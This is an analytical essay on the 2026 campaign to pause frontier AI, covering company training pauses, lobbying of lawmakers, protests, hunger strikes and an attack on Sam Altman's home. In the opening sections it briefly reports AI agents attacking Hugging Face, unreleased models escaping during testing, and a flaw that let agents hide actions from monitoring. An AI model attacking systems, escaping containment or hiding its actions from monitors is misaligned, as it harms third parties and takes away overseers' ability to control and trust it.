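Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. Six days before he announced it, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that people at both companies were debating whether to train new models at all. That debate might have caused the delay, but the article can't have, because it quoted Anthropic's spokesperson mentioning a delay to pretraining.

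Politics may also explain the delay. Sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei used the same essay to ask Congress for laws that would let the government halt dangerous development and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. It is easier to ask for this after delaying your own model. Anthropic may also have needed the time, since it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was still replacing software from outside suppliers.

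Some evidence could show whether each pause resulted from the incident, employee pressure, or public and government pressure. Dated internal messages would show who first proposed the pause and whether they did so before the incident. If a company also paused after incidents that no outsider knew about, public and government pressure probably wasn't the main cause. Requiring a technical test before restarting suggests that the incident caused the pause, while requiring approval from worried staff suggests employee pressure, and requiring approval from officials suggests government pressure.

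Comparing similar incidents at companies with more and less active staff would also help, though there are so few such companies that an answer could take years. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have the same access as employees. Those evaluators could start keeping records of these incidents now, before people come to remember their reasons for pausing as better than they were.

### Since October

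OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

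On the day training resumed, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust it needed to keep its systems safe. Outsiders can't tell whether it was punishing carelessness or dissent. Many of its employees probably can't either, and that uncertainty alone could make them more cautious about speaking out.

By late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken to Mills. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Because the sources were anonymous and chose to talk, their accounts can't establish how common these views are.

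One proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build a better one. Unreleased models can also escape, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did during internal testing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

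On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman argued for limiting how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, but didn't announce a new pause at OpenAI. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027, and Amodei says it will wait longer if he isn't satisfied with its security by then.

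## Volunteers who lobby lawmakers

While employees of AI companies can threaten to resign, other citizens can threaten to vote for somebody else, but only if their politicians know they care about AI.

### Why a persuaded lawmaker may do nothing

At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, a Belgian member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes base much of their case for a mass movement on her request. They describe an imaginary member who hears an excellent briefing and believes it. To act on it, she would have to oppose an industry whose investment her government is seeking, and move before colleagues who would rather wait. None of her voters has mentioned the subject, so she returns to the issues they do write about.

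A politician also has to consider her reputation. Fournes used to work in finance, where a fund manager can keep his clients if he loses money in a year when everyone does, but goes broke if he loses alone. Similarly, a politician who warns about AI alone takes all the blame if she is wrong. The risk to each politician falls as more speak up.

Some lawmakers don't know what to do. Leticia García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI to ask, "what can I do about it?" She now suggests a next step much earlier in the conversation. In Australia, an aide told a PauseAI volunteer that frontier AI wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

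When a lawmaker asks to see public support, it can also be a polite way to say no. PauseAI has a reason to believe Bricmont meant what she said, because it wants donors to pay for building that support. But a volunteer in Pittsburgh heard much the same thing in 2026. A congressional aide who was already worried about extinction had urged his boss to take the risk more seriously, and his boss kept replying that he needed to see that it was a top priority for his constituents.

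### Tilly's four signals

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress people in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy supporters seem respectable and well informed, united supporters want the same thing, and committed supporters will give up time or comfort for it. Tilly was mainly writing about public displays such as marches and petitions, but these four qualities also help to compare ways of contacting a politician.

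| | Worthiness | Unity | Numbers | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form email | Low, since the senders all sound alike | High, since everyone asks for the same thing | High, if many people send it | Low, since it takes about a minute |
| Personal letter | Higher, since writers can describe their own work and worries | Varies, since writers may ask for different things | Usually low | Moderate |
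| Meeting | High, if the visitors can answer questions | High, if they agree on a request first | Low, unless they speak for a larger group | High, especially if they come back |

Making messages easier to send increases their number but lowers the commitment each one shows. PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, lets people write to their representatives in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes argue that clumsy letters do no harm, because experts make the argument and the letters only have to show that voters care.

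Politicians have to guess how much the people who write to them care about an issue. If 500 people send a form email about AI and 2% of them would change their vote over it, that is ten votes. If 40 people write their own letters and 30% would change their vote, that is twelve. The politician can't see either percentage, so the effort behind each message is one of the few clues.

American congressional staff mostly say that lawmakers are influenced more by messages that take constituents more effort. In a survey published in 2011, the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, asked staff what would sway an undecided member. Nearly all said that visits from constituents would have at least some influence, around nine in ten said the same of individual letters and emails, and only about half said it of form emails. These are impressions, though, and few aides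 would want to admit that meeting voters makes no difference.

Experiments give better evidence that contact can change votes. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave half the legislators poll results from their own districts, and those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion. So contact may work partly by giving politicians new information.

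Neither study compared form emails, letters and meetings. The effect on a vote to pause AI could be much smaller than the effect on a vote for an anti-bullying bill, which a state legislator can back without opposing one of the richest industries in the world.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's lobbying began with paid staff rather than voters. From late 2024, the staff asked British parliamentarians to meet with them and sign a statement. The statement mentions the risk of extinction and says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Its signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs warned García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

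By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily until the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, when they began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. She says that emails from constituents helped at this stage, as did public alarm about sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

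lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that 125 parliamentarians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, about half of them in the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who hadn't already supported the campaign signed afterwards.

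lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for its size. The comparison comes from members of the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The article declares both facts. Speed is also a generous measure. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. It had far more staff and took three and a half years, but it ended with the Climate Change Act.

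Voters played a small direct part in ControlAI's result. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings with an uncommitted politician. However, if an email persuaded an MP to accept a meeting, any signature that followed is credited to the briefing, even though a voter helped bring it about.

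ControlAI could test whether messages from voters help its lobbying by choosing MPs at random and asking subscribers in those constituencies to write to them before its staff request a meeting. If those MPs agreed to meet and signed more often than the others, the difference would measure the effect of the messages.

### MicroCommit and local groups

Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reports that its MicroCommit tool has more than 1,500 users and has sent 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". That would be about 90 messages per MicroCommit user, so subscribers to ControlAI's own mailing list probably sent most of them. The list has over 200,000 subscribers, about three quarters of them American. The total doesn't show how many lawmakers received the messages or whether any of them changed position.

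Local groups send fewer messages but can build relationships with lawmakers' offices. The Pittsburgh volunteer started a coalition in February 2026 and spent two to six hours a week on it. A small coalition, including the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union, was enough to be taken seriously at the first meeting with a congressional aide, though the volunteer had expected to need at least fifteen member organisations. Because the volunteer had met the office before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they could send it reliable coverage of the attack. That led to a longer meeting with the aide responsible for AI. The representative had not yet made a public statement or introduced a bill.

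PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and in Tasmania a single letter from a volunteer led to the offer of a meeting. Da Rui and Fournes also credit the Brussels conference with prompting Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, to suggest extending a code of practice. The extended code could restrict development once models passed certain levels of capability. Benifei's suggestion is substantive, but the EU would still have to adopt it.

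In Britain, PauseAI hopes to have 20 volunteers in every MP's constituency. In 2026, it counted about 100 people who would fairly reliably take part when asked, about one for every six or seven MPs. About 20 gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes. A group that size can impress some MPs by sending well-prepared visitors, but it can't yet show many MPs that large numbers of their constituents care about the issue.

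### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments. Reporting on the letter, *Time* established that Google DeepMind had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

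PauseAI UK presents these events together but stops short of claiming that one caused the other. The letter may have helped, since it brought politicians and a famous magazine into the dispute. But Google might already have planned to share Gemini 3 Pro. The institute had its own reasons to ask for access, and a more important model might have received more outside testing anyway.

Early access following the letter would be weak evidence that the letter caused it, even if the letter did make access more likely. Suppose Google had a 60% chance of granting early access without the letter and an 80% chance with it, and the letter never led Google to refuse access it would otherwise have granted. Then in three out of four cases where Google granted access after the letter, it would have done so anyway.

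Records could help show whether the letter led to the tests. If Google and the institute began arranging them before August, the letter probably wasn't the cause. If Google had refused until the letter appeared and then quickly agreed, PauseAI UK would have a much stronger claim to credit.

Early access also depended on Google's goodwill. The British government still had no legal power to demand it in November 2026, when the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists this among the gaps in British law.

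### The Westminster debate

PauseAI UK also proposed and helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025. MPs can question a minister there but can't pass a law. The group sent a memo to every MP and drafted parts of some speeches. It later told potential donors that this had put it in a strong position to work with those MPs on amendments.

PauseAI UK told a reader that it believed three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, had used its notes. Mohamed later tabled one of the group's proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill and asked for its help with questions in Parliament. Lake stayed in touch but didn't table the amendment. The group also told the reader that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff had come to its documentary screening in Parliament two months before the debate.

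After the reader's questions, outsiders could check what had been a vague claim of influence. Mohamed's amendment is the best evidence, because he took a specific action using the group's proposal. It is harder to credit any one group with influencing Lake, because he is also a named supporter on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page. García Martínez also lists MPs' calls for a ban on superintelligence, made in debates that December, as progress for ControlAI, so two groups could easily count the same speech.

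### Encode and the California bills

Young volunteers helped the effort make more progress in California. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, aged 15, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk scores. Outside groups can sponsor bills in California, which usually means helping to write them and organising support. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, two bills on frontier AI by the state senator Scott Wiener.

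SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them.

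Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. This bill dropped the audits and the ban on dangerous releases. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents, and it bars them from punishing certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

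Encode sponsored both bills, so its support can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The second bill's weaker requirements, the governor's own experts and Anthropic's endorsement are better explanations. Encode may still have mattered by helping to bring that bill so soon after the veto. OpenAI evidently paid attention to the group. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had subpoenaed him during its legal fight with Elon Musk and asked for his messages about SB 53.

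Encode was no longer purely a volunteer group by then, since it had a general counsel. It combined young people who could speak for their generation with professionals who could negotiate a bill's wording. Comparing a bill's successive drafts with Encode's proposals would show more about the group's influence than counting its members.

### Voters, lobbyists and ministers

Britain has had more briefings than California but still has no frontier AI law. One reason may be that ControlAI mostly briefed ordinary members of Parliament, but the government largely controls which bills pass. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, so the imbalance doesn't prove that the companies got their way.

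Donating money can also help people get access to lawmakers. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 American congressional offices to meet some of its local supporters. When the group revealed that these supporters were political donors, members of Congress and senior aides took part three to four times as often. Volunteers who can't donate much need to give senior people another reason to meet them, such as a large number of local voters.

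By September 2026, ControlAI's supporters in Parliament were asking for much more than the original statement had. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

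Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected Sobel's to stall after its next debate, due on 13 November. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go and which risks they should cover.

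On 30 November, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI, with more openness from developers and independent checks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This partly matches what the 70 parliamentarians had asked for, though he didn't propose a ban.

Burnham gave other reasons, citing a letter from the AI Security Institute that warned AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The parliamentarians may have made it seem normal to propose an international agreement, but he had plenty of reason to act without them.

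### Would any of these laws slow AI?

SB 53, the only one of these bills to become law, probably does little to slow AI development directly. A company can publish its plans, report its accidents and keep training. The law makes it riskier to ignore a published promise to stop, but a company can revise the promise if it explains why.

Bills that would do more have not advanced so far. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development until a new government department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that both were still in committee. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts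 it among three serious federal bills on frontier AI.

| Bill | Latest position | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Could have delayed a dangerous release |
| SB 53, California | Law since 2025 | Little direct effect |
| Sobel's bill, Britain | Opposed by the government | Would restrict work in Britain, but not elsewhere |
| Sanders and Casar's bills, United States | In committee | Would halt the training of advanced models for a time |
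| MONITOR Act, United States | Proposed by December 2026 | Could delay releases, though a company might keep using a model internally |

American voters have started to send the signal that Bricmont asked for. In an exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI still wasn't among the top three issues, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction risk, and volunteers' letters can't account for a change this large.

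If Congress passed a law to slow AI, the president, who opposes binding rules, could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them. A volunteer with a Republican representative may therefore have more influence than one whose representative already agrees.

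## Marches, hunger strikes, direct action and violence

Unlike lobbyists, protesters don't need an appointment. A march shows politicians how many people care about an issue and gives reporters something to photograph. It also introduces worried people to one another, and some of them go on to volunteer. Protesters who block a door or interrupt a speech hope to make a company's work slower or more embarrassing.

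Large rallies can change votes. On 15 April 2009, hundreds of thousands of Americans, far more than have joined any AI protest, attended Tea Party rallies against taxes and government spending. Andreas Madestam and three other economists compared places where it rained that day with places that were usually as likely to get rain but stayed dry. Because the rain fell by chance, the comparison works almost like an experiment. The dry places had bigger rallies, and Republicans won more votes there in the following year's elections.

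Protesters have a harder time raising a company's costs. If they delay 1,000 employees by an hour, the company loses a little more than half a year of one full-time employee's work, which a frontier company can easily absorb. Embarrassment may hurt it more, because the employees who walk past the protesters include researchers it would struggle to replace.

### The marches and what followed them

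Two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Joseph Miller, who now runs the group, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that he turned up and found only the organiser.

PauseAI and its partners called protests for 21 October 2023 in seven places in six countries, according to their announcement, *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*. They planned another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where governments were meeting for the first international summit on AI safety. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) mentions a ControlAI and YouGov poll from the same period, in which 60% of people in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. About 20 people came to PauseAI's British protest that November. The following May, PauseAI held protests in 13 countries shortly before a summit in Seoul, and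 about 20 people came to the one in London.

| Date | Protest in Britain | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Outside Google DeepMind | 2 |
| November 2023 | PauseAI protest in the month of the Bletchley summit | About 20 |
| May 2024 | Before the Seoul summit | About 20 |
| June 2025 | Outside Google DeepMind | About 75 |
| February 2026 | March through King's Cross with Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
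| November 2026 | March from the BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds" |

In February 2026, the marchers passed the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) said they wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. They also complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but hadn't started a consultation. Dario Amodei called for slower development nearly seven months later, but the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation happened in between, so the march explains little of his decision.

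In March, Michael Trazzi's group Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco with a similar demand, asking chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else paused too. The group held another rally in the city on 17 September, outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters, even though Coxon's warning had been in the news that month.

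On 21 November, PauseAI UK supporters marched to the prime minister's office rather than a company's. They called for tighter regulation and carried placards with messages such as "Just don't build AGI", according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Andy Burnham made his G20 promise nine days later, but governments usually take longer than that to prepare such a proposal.

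Pull the Plug called its own march, the March Against the Machines, for 5 December. It chose the same starting point, offered bus places to people who could pay little, and planned a public assembly afterwards. The group wants regulation and more democratic control of AI, not specifically a pause, so a combined count of its marchers and PauseAI's would be weak evidence of support for a pause.

### Does turnout double every seven months?

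PauseAI UK says its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months. Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 is 3.9 doublings in 27 months, or one every 6.9 months.

But PauseAI UK says its supporters and Pull the Plug's came to the February march in equal numbers. Counting only the 150 or so who came with PauseAI gives 2.9 doublings, or one every 9.3 months. Miller thinks 150 is too low because many people came for both groups.

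The doubling time depends on the starting date too. About 20 people also came in May 2024, and measuring from then to the full 300 gives 5.4 months.

Even the figure of 300 is uncertain. It is Transformer's estimate of the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account for Extinction Rebellion UK, recalls marching with "thousands". Miller treats all the figures as rough because people come and go and a moving crowd is hard to count.

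He also says turnout depends heavily on how much work he puts into organising. A protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy. So the growth partly reflects PauseAI UK getting better at organising, and isn't a direct measure of public concern about AI.

If 300 people marched in February 2026 and turnout doubled every seven months, about 730 should have marched in November. PauseAI UK had hoped for at least 600 at its next big protest. A News and Yeni Şafak both reported "hundreds", which is consistent with either 300 or 730.

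There is a good case for a lower forecast. The November march was PauseAI UK's own event, so the fairer starting point may be the 150 people who came with PauseAI in February. If that number doubled every 9.3 months, it would have reached about 290 by November. If 300 people came in November, the first forecast was far too high and the second was nearly right. Someone counting marchers with a clicker at one point on the route could settle this at the next march.

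Whatever the exact number, few of the people who joined the campaign in September marched. Foot reported that tens of thousands had signed up within days. If 20,000 had signed up and 730 people marched, fewer than 4% of those who signed up took part, though many probably lived too far from London.

### From a larger march to a government that acts

PauseAI UK describes one way its protests could succeed: an AI disaster short of extinction frightens the public, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister opens talks on a global pause.

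Steady growth wouldn't produce a march of a million people soon. If marches start at 300 people and double in size every seven months, they reach a million at the end of 2032. If they start at 150 and double every 9.3 months, they reach a million at the end of 2035. Many campaigners expect AGI before either date, so they would need a disaster to bring out far more people than steady growth would.

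A commenter who had examined the turnout figures roughly estimated the plan's chances. He gave a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance that a disaster would increase turnout enough, and a 10% chance that the government would then act because of the protest, for a combined chance of 0.5%.

Miller objected that the last two chances aren't independent, because a government is much more likely to respond to a protest after a disaster. He thought the government would be fairly likely to act in that case, and put the chance of the disaster at about 30%. If "fairly likely" means 50%, the result is 7.5%, fifteen times the commenter's estimate.

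The growth of the protests matters least in this calculation. If the protests were certain to keep doubling, the commenter's estimate would rise only from 0.5% to 1%. Raising the chance of a disaster from 10% to 30% would triple the estimate, and raising the chance that the government acts from 10% to 50% would multiply it by five. PauseAI UK doesn't want to make a disaster more likely, so the government's response is the factor to work on. The group could make government action more likely by preparing a detailed proposal and winning over MPs beforehand. A large march might still help to persuade them.

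Neither estimate measures how much difference PauseAI UK itself would make. The commenter pointed out that a frightened public might march without the group, and that a British government might not be able to bring the United States and China into a treaty. Either possibility would lower the figure.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, last ate on 31 August 2025, before beginning a fast outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Almost two weeks later, The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he had since taken only water, vitamins and electrolytes. It also reported that he gave nutritional advice by video call to Denys Sheremet, who was fasting outside Google DeepMind in London.

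Trazzi, then 29 and a former AI safety researcher, had started the London strike with Sheremet. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer that companies respond to pressure when protesters get attention "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He wanted Demis Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would release no new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to a pause, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind*. Trazzi stopped after about a week, while Reichstadter and Sheremet carried on.

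The strikers were very few but highly committed, which attracted reporters. In *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, Waite (2025) interviewed the London strikers for Dazed, a fashion and culture magazine whose readers probably seldom visit AI safety forums.

Trazzi said Mahatma Gandhi had inspired him, but Gandhi had leverage that the AI strikers lacked. Millions of Indians followed him, and the British authorities feared what might happen if he died. A company that expects little public anger can wait for a striker to give up. A fast also gets more dangerous the longer it lasts, so strikers can't keep up the pressure for months as weekly picketers could.

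By February 2026, PauseAI was telling reporters that Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle. That is the closest thing to a response to Trazzi's demand, but it is weaker than the promise Trazzi asked for. Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race since DeepMind's early years, so he could well have said this even if there had been no hunger strike outside his office.

### Breaking the law and interrupting dinner

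PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal, and this rule led to its split with Stop AI's founders. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law without violence and accepting the consequences. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's approach to that of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

The Hans India reports that Reichstadter founded Stop AI. He once chained shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and was awaiting trial for this during his hunger strike. Activists often see a trial as another chance to make their case in public, as the suffragettes and the civil rights movement did. Stop AI campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which goes further than what PauseAI wants.

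Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent but favours direct action, mainly interrupting events. It has about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to a *Guardian* article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. In September 2026, one member climbed onto a chair at a London conference where people from OpenAI and Amazon were speaking, and told the audience that the men in charge of AI were at best "completely incompetent". A video of the interruption got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the *Washington Post* reported on it. The following month, activists unfurled a banner at a hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak.

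By these numbers, interrupting a conference is a very efficient way to get attention, since the video received about 500 likes for every member of the group. But a like takes even less effort than a form email, and many of the people who liked the video probably don't live in Britain. Pull the Plug would learn more by counting how many viewers came to a meeting afterwards.

### What a radical flank does to everyone else

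The radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more confrontational tactics than the rest. It can help moderate groups by making them look reasonable and getting more people to talk about the issue, or it can harm them if the public dislikes the tactics and blames the whole movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the harmful effect is particularly likely when people turn to violence.

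Social Change Lab studied this in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, spent several days blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

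A rise of 2.6 percentage points in that sample is a net change of about 37 people. Everyone in Britain could have heard about the protests, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. World leaders were also in Egypt that week for the annual UN climate talks, which could have made people feel warmer towards environmental groups.

The lab had also commissioned three surveys of around 2,000 people each about Just Stop Oil's protests in the spring of 2022. It found no drop in support for climate policies, and the share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. These results suggest that disruption does not always cause a backlash, though the surveys have the same weakness.

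Experiments address that weakness by randomly assigning what each person reads. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they had read about another group in the same movement that used radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

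In an earlier set of six experiments, Feinberg and Willer had also found that people supported a movement less when its activists blocked roads or vandalised property. The findings are compatible, since people may like a group less for blocking roads and like a moderate group more for not doing so.

Real violence has had worse results. Omar Wasow studied American protests of the 1960s, using rainfall in April 1968 to separate the effect of violent protests from other causes. He estimated that the violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. Peaceful protests tended to help the civil rights movement.

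AI safety groups may benefit less from a radical flank than Friends of the Earth did. Half the people in the survey already supported Friends of the Earth, which had been campaigning for about 50 years. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI, and could easily confuse it with Stop AI, Stop the AI Race or Pull the Plug. In the 2022 experiments, participants had just read a description of the moderate group, so they could tell it apart from the radical one.

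Politicians are more likely to distinguish moderate groups from radical ones if they know the groups, so a moderate group benefits from the contrast only if it has already introduced itself. For example, an MP who has met ControlAI's staff may find their briefing more reasonable after a protester shouts at a dinner.

### The OpenAI lockdown

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place because of a threat reportedly made by a 27-year-old senior member of Stop AI. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. Stop AI said the man had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police and OpenAI's security staff. No attack on the company followed.

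Members of Stop AI apparently noticed that a fellow member had changed and warned the people he might hurt. If he had had the same thoughts alone at home, perhaps nobody would have known. Someone who read only the headlines would miss this and conclude that the group had produced a dangerous person.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, of the attack, and say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail* (Gold, 2026) reported that he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives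 and investors.

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, though somebody had flagged one as "ambiguous". Discord banned him after the attack.

In May, he pleaded not guilty in a California court to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Federal prosecutors have also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and destroying property with explosives, which carries up to 20.

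His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was having a mental health crisis and didn't want to hurt anyone. In WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026), she calls the case a "property crime, at best" and accuses prosecutors of trying to please a billionaire. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that the attack was targeted and that she would have brought the same charges whoever the victim was. The judge ordered a mental health evaluation at Ward's request.

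By June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

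Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside the same house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. The suspicion of negligence is a reason not to count the shot as a second attack by someone worried about AI, unless there is evidence of that motive.

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the firebombing. OpenAI said it welcomed good-faith debate but that violence had no place in it. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*).

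The attack makes it harder for the public to distinguish the moderates from the radicals. PauseAI can point to its rule against breaking the law, but a critic can reply that the accused man had used its forum. Even so, more than 70 British parliamentarians backed a ban on superintelligence five months later, though others may have stayed away because of the attack.

Violence is also unlikely to slow AI. If OpenAI lost its chief executive, it would still have its researchers and models, and its rivals would carry on. Violence would more likely lead to tighter security, more secrecy and less willingness to listen to critics.

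### Does organising feed violence or prevent it?

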